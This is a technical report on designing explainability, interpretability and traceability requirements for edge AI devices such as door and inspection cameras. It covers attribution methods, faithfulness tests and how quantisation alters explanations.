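# Explainability, interpretability and traceability as design requirements for deployed edge AI systems

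## What the three properties mean for AI that runs on a device

Edge AI runs a trained machine-learning model on or beside the device that needs its output, instead of in a remote data centre. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training on examples. Phones, factory cameras, cars, aircraft computers and robots can all run such models. The output often leads to an action within a fraction of a second, with no engineer present, so the people who build, approve, use and investigate these systems want a way to find out what happened and why. Explainability concerns the reasons a person receives for an output. Interpretability concerns how far a specialist can follow the model's workings. Traceability concerns the records that link an output to the data, software and model version used to produce it.

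*SoK* (Wingarz, Lauscher et al., 2024), a survey of security and safety in edge AI, describes edge hardware ranging from wearables that analyse readings next to the body to small data centres inside factories. All of this hardware is close to the source of the data.

### From the sensor to the action

One example is a camera that unlocks the staff entrance of a hospital. Its image sensor captures a picture, and ordinary software finds the face, crops it and scales it to a fixed size. A neural network, a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic, turns the cropped image into a list of numbers that summarises the face. Ordinary software then compares this list with those on file for enrolled staff and calculates a similarity score between 0 and 1 for each. The controller releases the lock only if the best score reaches a threshold, such as 0.80.

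If the camera refuses entry to a nurse who works there, the network may have produced a poor summary of her face, but the cause could also be a dirty lens, a badly cropped image, a missing entry on file or a poorly chosen threshold. Toussaint and Ding (2020), in *Machine Learning Systems in the IoT*, point out that the code for training and running a model is only a small part of the system around it. An explanation that covers only the network can therefore miss the cause.

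The hospital could stream every picture to a larger model in a data centre. Wingarz and colleagues give the usual reasons to compute locally instead, which are that it cuts delay, saves network capacity and keeps private data closer to where it is collected. Local computation also keeps working when the connection drops, which is important for a door. Toussaint and Ding describe wireless links as noisy, lossy and limited in range and capacity, and advise designers to plan for losing the connection completely while the model is running.

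Running a model locally mainly strains the device's memory and energy. A battery-powered device has to divide its small supply of both among collecting data, compressing and encrypting it, communicating and running the model. Larger models take more storage and need more calculations for each output, which drains the battery faster. These limits vary by device. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey on Trustworthy Edge Intelligence* that compression techniques let high-end smartphones run language models with up to 33 billion parameters, while a battery-powered sensor may have room for only a tiny fraction of that.

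Response time is a separate limit. The nurse can wait a second or two, but a car approaching a pedestrian has much less time. Computing an explanation on the device uses processor time that the decision also needs. *Explainability and Interpretability Concepts for Edge AI Systems*, a 2023 book chapter by Vermesan, Piuri and colleagues, therefore lists running time alongside accuracy among the measures of an explanation method. Wang and colleagues call for explanations that are comprehensive but still fit the device's computing budget. A designer may have to settle for a simple explanation on the device and a fuller one later from a larger machine.

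An intermittent connection also complicates record-keeping. Logs accumulate on the camera until it can send them, and a camera with little storage has to delete data. Updates arrive late or not at all, so cameras at two doors in one hospital may well run different model versions for weeks. Models need updates because conditions come to differ from their training data, for example when staff start wearing masks or the hospital changes its lighting. Wingarz and colleagues consider this maintenance significantly harder across scattered devices than in a central system, particularly when several organisations share responsibility for the models.

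Edge devices are often easier to tamper with than servers in a data centre, which has guards and continuous monitoring. A door camera that recognises staff faces, for example, may hang on an outside wall, where anyone with a screwdriver can open it. An attacker could copy the model, read out the staff's face data or install altered software. If the only log of refused entries is stored inside the camera, anyone who steals the camera also takes the log.

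### The trained model and the deployed model

The model that runs on a device is rarely identical to the one that was trained. Developers produce the trained model on powerful computers, usually with 32-bit floating-point numbers. A converter then rewrites it in a format the device can read, merging some operations and replacing others that the device's chip lacks. Quantisation reduces the precision of the numbers. Finally, a compiler produces the deployed model by turning everything into instructions for one particular chip and fixing the order of the arithmetic. The *Concept Paper*, guidance on machine learning in aviation from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), calls the deployed model the "inference model".

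Quantisation saves memory by storing each parameter less precisely. Suppose all the parameters in one layer lie between −1 and 1, and the device stores each as a whole number *q* from −127 to 127. Each step is then *s* = 1/127, or about 0.0079. The converter computes *q* = round(*r*/*s*) for each original parameter *r*, and the device later uses *s* × *q* in its place. For example, the converter turns 0.300 into 38, which the device uses as 0.2992. Rounding changes a parameter by at most half a step, about 0.004. Each number takes 8 bits instead of 32, so a network with 10 million parameters shrinks from 40 megabytes to 10.

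A single error of that size is harmless, but the network contains millions of them, and each layer passes its errors on to the next. Many cancel out, and the final score hardly changes for most faces. The errors are most likely to change the decision when a score is near the threshold. If the trained model scores the nurse's picture at 0.803 and the deployed model scores it at 0.797, the first opens the door and the second does not, even though both may be equally accurate on a large test set. Toussaint and Ding report that stronger compression, to only 1 to 3 bits per number, makes networks extremely efficient but reduces their predictive accuracy. They also describe pruning, which deletes parameters that seem to contribute little, and complain that the field lacked standard benchmarks for judging its effects.

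Other things besides quantisation can make the two versions differ. The camera may resize pictures differently from the training software, or its chip may add numbers in a different order and round differently. To measure the combined effect, a developer has to run the same pictures through both versions and count the decisions that change, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in average accuracy.

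The workflow that Vermesan and colleagues propose assigns interpretability to training, evaluation and quality assurance, and explainability to the deployed model. If engineers take that division literally, they could study the trained model carefully and still know little about the deployed version that refused the nurse.

### Competing definitions

Vermesan and colleagues first define explainability as the ability to explain a model's decision-making in terms the end user understands. They define interpretability as the ability to understand that decision-making, which concerns the model's inner workings and is mainly for AI experts. Later in the same chapter, explainability covers the inner workings instead, as it concerns how to put a system's internal mechanisms into human terms. Interpretability then concerns how far cause and effect can be observed within the system. Two contracts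 could therefore use the same word to ask for different products, if one followed the earlier definitions and the other the later ones. Vermesan and colleagues say the field has no standard definitions.

EASA instead treats interpretability as part of explainability. It defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, at a suitable level of detail and at a suitable time, about how an application produces its results. This includes both the information users need to interpret the model and the information the end user needs to understand a result. The agency also distinguishes this capability from an explanation, which is the specific information someone receives, and warns that its definition may change as research progresses.

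In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. It notes a "terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopts explainability as the umbrella term. It defines a system as explainable if the particular people to whom its behavior must be explained can understand why it behaves as it does. The draft that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025 had no entry for plain "interpretability", but it defined *intrinsic* interpretability as the property of a model whose own structure or content holds its criteria and decision process in an intelligible way. A note added that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually qualify.

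In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, Ward instead uses interpretability as the broad term. It covers both transparent models and explanations constructed afterwards for opaque ones.

The differences between these definitions matter in practice because buyers put the words into specifications. Suppose the hospital orders an "interpretable" camera and the supplier delivers an opaque network with a tool that colours the parts of the face that seem to have counted most, based on scores known as attributions. The supplier has a fair claim to have met the order under Ward's usage, but the camera fails the draft's test of intrinsic interpretability.

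Traceability is less disputed, mainly because fewer people define it. Vermesan and colleagues mention it in passing, and the ISO/IEC draft has no entry for it. EASA defines traceability *of data* as the ability to follow a data input through sampling, labelling, processing and decision-making. Elsewhere in the same document, the agency uses "traceable" in an older engineering sense, for the link from a detailed requirement back to the higher-level requirement it serves. Both links are useful, and neither replaces the other. The engineering kind is also hard to maintain for learned components. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies traceability from a system's operating conditions down to its neural networks as a key remaining challenge under EASA's framework.

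From here on, explainability means a system's capacity to give a particular person usable reasons for an output in time for that person's task. Interpretability means the degree to which a competent person can examine the model itself and understand how it turns inputs into outputs. Traceability means the ability to use kept records to link an output or a component to the requirements, data, model version, software and inputs behind it. These definitions are deliberately narrower than the ISO/IEC umbrella definition because a device can have any one of the three properties without the other two.

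### One refusal at the door

Imagine three versions of the camera, each of which wrongly refuses the nurse.

One version of the camera runs a large, opaque network and keeps no records. When it rejects a user, its panel displays "Too little light on your face. Step under the lamp and try again." She does, and gets in. The camera is explainable to her because she could understand the message and act on it. But it is neither traceable nor interpretable, since nobody can find out the next morning which model was running or what score she received, and an engineer who opened the network would find only a mass of numbers.

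Another version replaces the network with a small decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about four measured proportions of the face. The tree is interpretable because an engineer can read all of it in a few minutes and work out what it does with any set of measurements. The nurse sees only a red light, with no reason given. Because the camera logs nothing, the engineer cannot establish which measurements it took that night, or whether it was running the same tree as the one in the office.

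The third version is opaque to the engineer and gives the nurse no explanation, but it logs every decision with the time, the picture, the score, the threshold and a digital fingerprint of the model file. From these records, the security manager discovers that the door missed an update and was still running last month's model. The manager can find this out without knowing how the network recognises faces, but the records don't explain why last month's model gave the nurse a score of 0.71.

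Two further terms describe what people can do while the system is running. Observability is how well someone can determine a system's relevant internal state from what they can measure. A technician who sees only a green "online" light cannot tell a healthy camera from one with a fogged lens, but would have a much better chance if they also received picture brightness, recent scores and the model version. Controllability is how well a person or another system can bring the AI system into a chosen state in the time available. A receptionist who can release the lock within two seconds has control of the door. If the camera has lost its connection and cannot return to an earlier model, nobody has that kind of control over the model, however well they understand the fault. This report later covers the mathematical form of both ideas in control engineering and an international specification that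 builds on it. Car safety engineers use "controllability" to mean the ability of drivers and others to avoid harm, which this report always calls "automotive controllability".

### Turning a wish into a requirement

Specifications often include the sentence "The system shall be explainable", but an engineer can do almost nothing with it. EASA adopts criteria from aviation practice for a correct individual requirement, which must be unambiguous, verifiable, unique, consistent with the other requirements, and necessary. The sentence is ambiguous because it doesn't name an audience, and unverifiable because no test could show that a system had failed to meet it.

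Ward observes that projects need interpretability, in his broad sense, for different reasons. One project may have to explain accidents afterwards for legal purposes, while another may be unable to tolerate any accident and will put more weight on transparency that lets people predict how the model will behave. Explaining past events requires good records and an account of individual decisions, while prediction requires an understanding of the model's overall logic. Ward therefore recommends establishing what needs explaining, when and to whom. Developers mostly need the overall logic, while end users need reasons for single decisions. EASA sorts the audiences into four groups: those who develop a system, approve it, operate it or later analyse what it did. It adds that the time available for an explanation depends on who needs it, and an investigator can wait for weeks.

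A usable requirement thus has to name a recipient, a purpose, the content, a deadline, an acceptance test and the evidence that the test leaves behind. For the door camera it could look like this, with figures that are purely illustrative:

| Part | Requirement for the door camera |
|---|---|
| Recipient | The person whom the camera has just refused |
| Purpose | To get in at the next attempt, or to know at once that they must call reception |
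| Content | One of five messages, each with a next step: too little light on the face; face partly covered; face turned away; face not recognised; camera fault. No scores and no names |
| Deadline | 1.5 seconds after the refusal |
| Acceptance test | Testers stage 200 refusals, 40 per message, on production cameras running the deployed model. The panel shows the right message in at least 190 and meets the deadline in all 200. In the 120 trials that use enrolled staff and poor light, a covered face or a turned face, testers then correct that condition alone, and the camera admits the person in at least 108. Of 20 staff new to the camera, at least 18 take the right next step unaided |
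| Evidence | Timings, pictures and results for every trial, with the camera's serial number, software version and the fingerprint of the model file |

The retest after correcting one condition is the least obvious part of the table and probably the most valuable. The ISO/IEC draft of March 2025 distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected a decision, from a justification, which gives sufficient grounds for the decision whether or not they affected it. Its definition of "explanation" covers both. A panel that reported poor light as the cause every evening would often seem right, even when the actual cause was a surgical mask. If testers add light and the door still stays shut, the message was not faithful to what the system computed, or at best gave only part of the cause.

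The requirement bans displaying scores because strangers could use them to learn how to fool the camera. EASA describes "oracle" attacks, in which an attacker feeds a model carefully chosen inputs and learns from the outputs. If the camera displayed 0.74 for one altered photograph and 0.77 for the next, an attacker could tell which alteration worked better and keep adjusting. Details that help the nurse understand a decision can also help a burglar, so the requirement has to specify how much an explanation reveals.

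The reason "Face not recognised" gives little detail. It is enough for the nurse, who needs to know whom to call, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to reduce such refusals. The engineer's need should have its own requirement, and so should interpretability and traceability. A traceability requirement might be that the security manager can use a door number and a time to retrieve the picture, score, threshold and model version within one working day. Testers could pick 50 refusals at random, including some from periods without a connection, and check that the recorded model reproduces the recorded score from the recorded picture. Keeping pictures of faces also raises legal questions, which belong with the law on logging.

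A suitable test of interpretability, suggested by the draft's term "simulatability," is whether people can apply a model's criteria in their heads and arrive at its output. An engineer from outside the project could examine the deployed model and then try to predict its decisions on 30 new inputs. The decision tree would pass, but a large face-recognition network almost certainly would not. In that case the hospital would have to use a simpler, probably less accurate model or drop the interpretability requirement, and it is better to make that choice before buying the cameras.

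### Where the requirements lead

Requirements and test results contribute to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim in the hospital's case might be that a wrongly refused member of staff can still reach the ward within 30 seconds. That claim would depend on narrower ones: that the panel shows the right next step, that reception answers the call button, and that the receptionist can release the lock even when the camera has failed. Each needs its own evidence. The manual release is a fallback, a simpler function that takes over when the model's output should not be used. It matters more to this argument than the explanation does, because even a perfect explanation does not open the door.

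Ward similarly treats interpretability as only one way among others to provide assurance that a system is safe enough. How much interpretability contributes depends on which claim it supports and whether the evidence comes from the system in service. If the supplier sends out a new model with coarser quantisation, the 200 staged refusals tested a model the camera no longer runs, and the hospital has no grounds for relying on the panel's messages until someone repeats the tests.

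## Explanations on a factory inspection camera, and how to test them

A factory inspection camera photographs each part on a production line and triggers an air jet or a mechanical arm to remove the parts that its model scores as defective. If a part passes every 500 milliseconds (ms), the camera makes 7,200 decisions an hour. An operator who finds sound parts in the reject bin wants to know why the camera rejected them. The usual aid is a heat map, a copy of the picture in which colours show an estimate of how much each area contributed to the model's score. A heat map helps only if the operator gets it soon enough to act on it and it reflects what the deployed model computed.

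### Inspection systems that run on small devices

Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao (2024), in *XEdgeAI*, combine on-device inspection with explanations in a phone app for checking power lines. They designed the app for the iPhone 11 Pro and used 1,242 aerial photographs to train and test networks that mark every pixel belonging to a cable or tower. They measure accuracy by overlap, the area shared by the network's outline and a human annotator's outline, divided by the total area the two cover. Compression cut their largest network from 174 to 140 megabytes and its average overlap from 86.35% to 83.95%. The smallest network shrank from 16.7 to 13.4 megabytes, and its average overlap fell from 77.82% to 75.48%.

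These sizes are odd because conversion to 8-bit numbers should have shrunk the files by about three-quarters, but 140 megabytes for the remaining 36.57 million parameters is about 4 bytes each, the size of a 32-bit number. Perhaps Nguyen and colleagues calculated the sizes from the parameter count, or perhaps the conversion missed most of the network and the whole saving came from pruning. They used PyTorch's dynamic quantisation function, which does not support convolutional layers (layers that slide small pattern detectors across an image), and those layers hold most of the parameters in such a network. A buyer who read "8-bit model" in the documentation might therefore misunderstand what was on the phone.

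The app shows a heat map and a written explanation. GPT-4 Vision, a large OpenAI model that runs in a data centre, writes the explanation, so it needs a network connection. The published prompt also gives GPT-4 Vision the annotator's correct outline, which nobody has for a new photograph. Nguyen and colleagues report no running times, although they acknowledge that written explanations may add delay.

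Better evidence on speed comes from a cheaper device. *Real-Time Conveyor Belt Defect Detection via Edge TPU-Accelerated YOLOv11* (2026) describes a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, with a plug-in Google chip for 8-bit neural-network arithmetic. The chip processed 30 to 40 images a second, each 320 pixels across, compared with about 10 on the Pi's own processor. It took 70 to 90 ms to get from sensor exposure to display, so a decision every 500 ms is easily achievable.

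High accuracy is also possible, at least on clean pictures. For *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) trained networks to sort photographs of steel into six kinds of surface defect. Their best network classified 99.26% of the test images correctly and took 60 ms per image on an ordinary processor, not counting the heat map. Its accuracy fell to 87.78% when they degraded the images mildly and below 40% when they degraded them more. The dataset contains no sound steel, so it can't be used to measure how often the network would reject sound parts on a line where nearly every part is sound. The system acts on its own only when the model's confidence in its top class is at least 0.90 and exceeds its confidence in the second by at least 0.10. Only 12% of the test images met both conditions, and a person would have had to check the rest.

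### How attribution methods work

Suppose the camera's model takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and gives it a defect score between 0 and 1. The simplest way to explain the score is occlusion, which covers one patch of the picture with neutral grey, runs the model again and records the fall in the score:

attribution of patch *i* = *f*(picture) − *f*(picture with patch *i* covered)

Occlusion covers one patch of the image and measures how much the model's rejection score drops. If the score drops from 0.95 to 0.30, the patch receives an attribution of 0.65. Occlusion needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any deployed model. It can fail badly when a part has two scratches and either one is enough for rejection. Covering either scratch leaves the score at 0.95 because the other is still visible, so both receive an attribution of zero.

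Grad-CAM works from inside a convolutional network. The last convolutional layer produces a set of small grids called feature maps, often 7 by 7 cells for a picture of this size. Each feature map *A*ₖ records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each area. Grad-CAM calculates the derivative of the defect score *y* with respect to every cell, meaning how much the score would change if that cell's value rose slightly. It averages the derivatives over each map to get a weight *a*ₖ, and then combines the maps:

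*a*ₖ = average over all cells of ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ

heat map = max(0, Σ *a*ₖ*A*ₖ)

For example, one feature map may have the value 4 in its top-left cell, where it detects a thin dark line, and another may have the value 2 in its bottom-right cell, where the metal is smooth. If their weights are 0.5 and −0.3, the top-left cell scores 2.0 and the bottom-right cell scores −0.6, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. The heat map then colours only the area with the line. Each cell covers about 32 by 32 pixels, so a hairline scratch and a stain beside it can appear as a single patch of colour.

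An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), avoids derivatives. It works on networks that end by averaging each feature map and adding the averages with fixed weights, because those weights can replace *a*ₖ.

Integrated gradients gives a score to every pixel. It also uses derivatives, but a derivative taken at the actual picture can mislead. When two scratches have already pushed the score close to its maximum, making either one slightly fainter changes almost nothing, and the derivatives are close to zero. Integrated gradients therefore starts from a reference picture *b*, such as plain grey, and fades in the real picture *x* over *m* steps, adding up the derivatives on the way:

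attribution of pixel *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × (1/*m*) × Σ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, taken at *b* + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *b*) for *k* = 1 to *m*

With enough steps, the attributions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), so engineers can easily check the arithmetic. If the score rises from 0.05 for a plain grey image to 0.95 for the part, the attributions should total 0.90.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a picture with *n* patches, the method considers every set *S* of patches that leaves out patch *i*, measures how much the score rises when patch *i* joins the set, and takes a weighted average:

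*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

Here *f*(*S*) is the score when only the patches in *S* are visible. For the part with two scratches, *f* is 0.05 with both covered and 0.95 with either or both visible. Each scratch adds 0.90 if it is uncovered first and nothing if it is uncovered second, which averages to 0.45 each. This explains the score much better than occlusion, which assigns zero to both scratches.

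Two methods that need less computation matter for the experiments below. LIME covers random groups of pixels, records the model's scores and fits a simple weighted sum to them, giving more influence to pictures that resemble the original. Vermesan and colleagues caution that this weighted sum is not guaranteed to have the same properties as the model. RISE, which Nguyen and colleagues chose for their app, covers random areas thousands of times and averages the patterns of visible areas, weighting each pattern by the score it produced.

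### What fits between two parts

If one run of the model takes 20 ms, the camera has time for 24 more runs in the 480 ms between its decision and the arrival of the next part. Dividing the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, so occlusion needs 197 runs, including one on the original image, or about 3.9 seconds. The times for the other methods vary widely, as the table shows. The figure for integrated gradients assumes that calculating the derivatives takes twice as long as a normal run.

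| Method | Extra computation for one picture | Time | Where to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | One weighted sum of the final feature maps | A small fraction of a run | On the camera, for every reject |
| Shapley values for 4 large regions | 15 runs | 0.3 s | On the camera, for selected rejects |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 runs with derivatives | 3 s | Later, on a machine that can calculate derivatives |
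| Occlusion, 196 patches | 196 runs | 3.9 s | Later, on the camera or elsewhere |
| RISE, 4,000 random masks | 4,000 runs | 80 s | Occasional studies |
| Shapley values for 196 patches, estimated from 100 random orders | About 19,600 runs | 6.5 minutes | Dropped |

Computing exact Shapley values for 196 patches would take 2¹⁹⁶ runs, or about 10⁵⁹, one for each combination of patches. Dividing the picture into four regions reduces this to 16 runs, including one on the original picture. Quarters are coarse, but they may be enough to show an operator which corner of the part to turn towards the light.

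*XAI-on-RAN* (2025), on explanations in mobile-phone networks, adds the time for the explanation to the latency of each decision. The camera doesn't have to work this way, because the air jet can fire before the explanation is computed. Explanations should run only in spare time and stop whenever a new picture arrives.

CAM is the natural choice for immediate use. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026) compares plain CAM with variants, such as one that shows only the strongest areas. The variants added at most about 0.2 ms for a batch of 16 images. These timings were measured on the experimental computer, not the intended small processor, and exclude the time needed to compute CAM itself. Still, they suggest that designers can choose the display for clarity without worrying much about speed.

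The camera also saves time by explaining only rejects. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) applies the same principle to detection, running a lightweight filter on every picture and a compute-heavy detector only on suspicious ones. If the camera rejects 1% of parts, it has a reject to explain every 50 seconds on average. It could spread the 196 runs for occlusion over the gaps between nine parts and finish in 4.5 seconds. A bad batch would soon produce more rejects than the camera could explain, so it also needs a rule for skipping some, such as explaining the first ten rejects in a row and then one in every twenty. The queue should store the model version with each picture, because otherwise the camera could use a new model to explain the old model's decision after an update.

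Explaining only rejects leaves out the defective parts that the camera accepts, which may do more harm than the sound parts it rejects. The factory should also keep a random sample of accepted parts, have people inspect them, and save the full set of explanations for any defect they find.

Faster hardware helps, though perhaps less than the reported figures suggest. *Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that a chip built for matrix arithmetic produced explanations 39 times faster than an ordinary processor and 4 times faster than a graphics processor. A camera that runs its model on such a chip already has much of that speedup. *ApproXAI* (Siddique, Khalil and Hoque, 2025) reports twice the energy efficiency of earlier accelerators by allowing slightly inexact arithmetic, but doubling the efficiency would not be enough to cut 6.5 minutes to half a second.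 *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) instead changes the algorithm, spacing its steps unevenly to reduce the delay.

Heat maps that take little compute may be most useful when the operator compares many of them. If twenty rejects in a row all have their hottest spot at the same place in the image, although the parts lie at different angles, the most likely cause is dirt on the lens. The maps thus make the state of the camera more observable, and the operator can clean the lens.

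### A model that engineers can read directly

The factory could avoid heat maps by choosing a model that people can follow. On a flat metal part under fixed lighting, ordinary image software can find dark streaks and measure them. The camera might reject any part with a streak longer than 2 mm that is at least 30% darker than the metal around it. The display could then show "streak, 3.1 mm, 42% darker". The decision is based on those numbers, so nobody has to test whether the explanation is faithful. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya note that such traditional methods are sensitive to lighting, noise and variations in the surface.

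Vermesan and colleagues claim that making a system more explainable and interpretable reduces its performance. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, calls this trade-off a myth. She argues that when the inputs are meaningful measurements, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. People who can read a model also notice errors in the data, and correcting those errors can make the next version more accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A model with a few readable rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS did.

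That example is strong evidence against a universal trade-off, but it concerns a table of facts about people. A single pixel, unlike an entry in that table, means nothing by itself. For images, Rudin points to prototype networks, which justify a classification by matching areas of the new picture to stored examples. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that such a network can match areas in ways that make no sense to people. JPEG compression, which cameras routinely apply, was enough to cause this. The case that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy is therefore weaker for images than for tables.

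A factory can test this on its own line without settling the general dispute. It can build the streak-measuring program in a few weeks and run both models on the same 500 defective parts. If the program misses six and the network misses five, the program is probably the better choice. If the program misses sixty, choosing it for its interpretability would mean missing 55 more of those parts.

Rudin's other argument is that an explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because it would then be the model itself. This is right, but an operator who only wants to know where to look for a scratch needs much less than that. Someone does have to check that the heat map reliably shows where to look.

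### Deletion and insertion tests

Checking whether the heat map covers the scratch is the obvious test, but it measures only plausibility, which is how well the explanation matches what people expect. The model may have rejected the part because of a reflection, in which case a heat map covering the scratch would be plausible but wrong. In the evaluation by Nguyen and colleagues, EigenGradCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, overlapped best with the marked objects, at 60.93% against 56.13% for RISE. However, RISE did far better on deletion and insertion, two tests of faithfulness.

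The deletion test removes areas from the picture in order of their attribution, starting with the highest, and runs the model after each removal. If the explanation is faithful, the score should fall quickly. The result is the area under the curve of the scores, and lower is better. Suppose a picture has four regions and its defect score is 0.92. A good explanation ranks the regions B, A, D, C, and a poor one ranks them in reverse:

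| Regions removed | Score with the good ranking | Score with the poor ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| All 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Area under the curve | 0.305 | 0.713 |

Each step covers a quarter of the picture, so the area for the good ranking is 0.25 × (0.92/2 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.08/2) = 0.305. The insertion test starts with an empty or blurred picture and restores the regions in the same order, so a larger area is better. With the same grey filling, the score starts at 0.08 and rises to 0.60, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 as B, A, D and C are restored, which gives an area of 0.713.

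Nguyen and colleagues report a deletion area of 0.123 for RISE and 0.521 for Grad-CAM, and an insertion area of 0.691 for RISE and 0.527 for Grad-CAM. RISE has an advantage on these tests because it builds its heat maps the same way the tests evaluate them, by covering parts of the picture and measuring the model's score. The same researchers invented RISE and proposed both tests. Nguyen and colleagues took these measurements on the original model, before compressing it for the phone.

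The fill used to replace deleted regions can distort a deletion test. On a steel part, a black square resembles a hole, so black fill may *raise* the defect score. Metal texture from a sound part is safer. Testers should also compare each explanation with random rankings of regions in the same picture, because they learn little about the explanation if the score falls quickly whatever they remove.

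Testers should also keep the bad heat maps in the sample. *Explainable Temporal Attention-based Defect Detection For Fillet Joints* (2026) uses a related test on pictures of welds, blocking the pixels outside the highlighted area and measuring how far the model's confidence drops. Its analysis then starts from the heat maps that caused no drop. This is a sensible way to learn where weld defects appear, but it cannot show how often Grad-CAM gives a poor explanation.

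### Randomised models and deliberate deception

A heat map can also look right for a reason unrelated to the model. Scratches are edges, so a simple edge detector will highlight a scratch without any knowledge of defects. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests for this problem. The first replaces a trained image network's learned parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. An explanation that depends on what the network learned should change drastically. The second compares maps from properly trained networks with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels, which could only memorise the answers.

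Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM kept producing almost the same maps after the researchers randomised the upper layers. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, because its maps still showed the object's outlines even when the numerical ranking of the pixels had changed.

Later work weakened some of these conclusions. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the outcome depends partly on the task. If the informative pixels all lie on one object against an empty background, even a random network may respond mainly to that object, so similar maps don't prove that the method ignores the model. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that maps of pure noise do very well on the check because they change completely every time. They also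 showed that strong signals from the untouched lower layers tend to stay strong when the layers above are randomised, so some similarity is expected.

The check is still worth running on the factory camera, mainly to reject methods. A supplier can randomise the model's final layers and repeat the heat maps for parts that have both a scratch and an engraved logo. If the maps still highlight the scratch but not the logo, something is wrong with the method, because a model with random final layers cannot distinguish a defect from a logo. If the maps change, that only justifies moving on to a deletion test.

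All these checks assume that nobody built the model to pass them. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models to deceive LIME and SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values. Both LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial variations of the original input. These often look unlike real data, so the researchers trained a detector to recognise them. Their model decided purely on a sensitive attribute, such as race, when the detector classified a record as real, and switched to a harmless feature when it classified the record as artificial. On data about criminal defendants, loan applicants and communities, LIME's explanations almost never named the sensitive attribute as the main reason. SHAP was harder to fool completely.

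*Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) repeated the attack and then replaced the artificial variations with more realistic ones. The detector recognised these less reliably, and the explanations exposed the bias more often. The experiments used tables, not pictures, but a grey square on a photograph of a part is very easy to detect, so a supplier whose model relied on the batch number stamped on each part could hide this in the same way. The best defence is to vary the real object. The buyer can stamp sound parts with the number of a bad batch, run them past the camera and count the rejects.

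### How compression changes explanations

Engineers often produce heat maps on a workstation with the trained model, because the software on the device cannot calculate derivatives. Even if it could, the derivatives of rounded numbers would be zero, since a rounded number stays the same under almost every tiny change. The heat maps therefore describe the workstation's model, which is similar but not identical to the one on the camera. The two models may agree on nearly every part they inspect and still rely on different areas of the image.

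Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, tested this assumption on everyday photographs. They compressed a network of 15.22 million parameters either by pruning or by distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. For each network, they measured how often the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map lay on the correct object, counting only images that network had classified correctly. The rate was 80.21% for the full network, 75.43% for a pruned network with 0.53 million parameters and 67.26% for a distilled one with 0.29 million.

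So a network can give the right answer with a worse heat map. But overall accuracy fell, with the standard score for predictions dropping from 91.83 to 87.42 after this pruning and to 76.91 after the distillation. Each percentage also covers a different set of images, because the networks did not get the same images right. The experiment therefore does not show that explanations can deteriorate while overall accuracy stays the same.

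To remedy this, Park and colleagues add a penalty during compression for any difference between the small network's heat maps and the large network's. This raised the distilled network's figure from 67.26% to 79.12%, and its prediction score from 76.91 to 80.86. Three other attribution methods that the penalty did not target also improved, though mostly by less, which suggests that the penalty does more than teach the network to produce attractive Grad-CAM maps.

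Quantisation comes closer to what the factory camera needs. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, reduced the parameters of five kinds of network to 8 and 4 bits and reported only a marginal loss of accuracy. They compared the heat maps before and after by correlation, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no linear relationship. The results at 8 bits depended heavily on the design of the network:

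| Network | Grad-CAM correlation | LIME correlation | LIME overlap of the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.799 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.963 | 0.692 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.384 | 0.168 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.228 | 0.143 |

The last column gives the area shared by the most important 20% of pixels in each map, divided by the total area they cover. Two random selections would score about 0.11, so the two LIME maps for EfficientNet-B0 agreed hardly more than they would by chance. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, the small, efficient designs that engineers tend to choose for edge devices, had the worst results.

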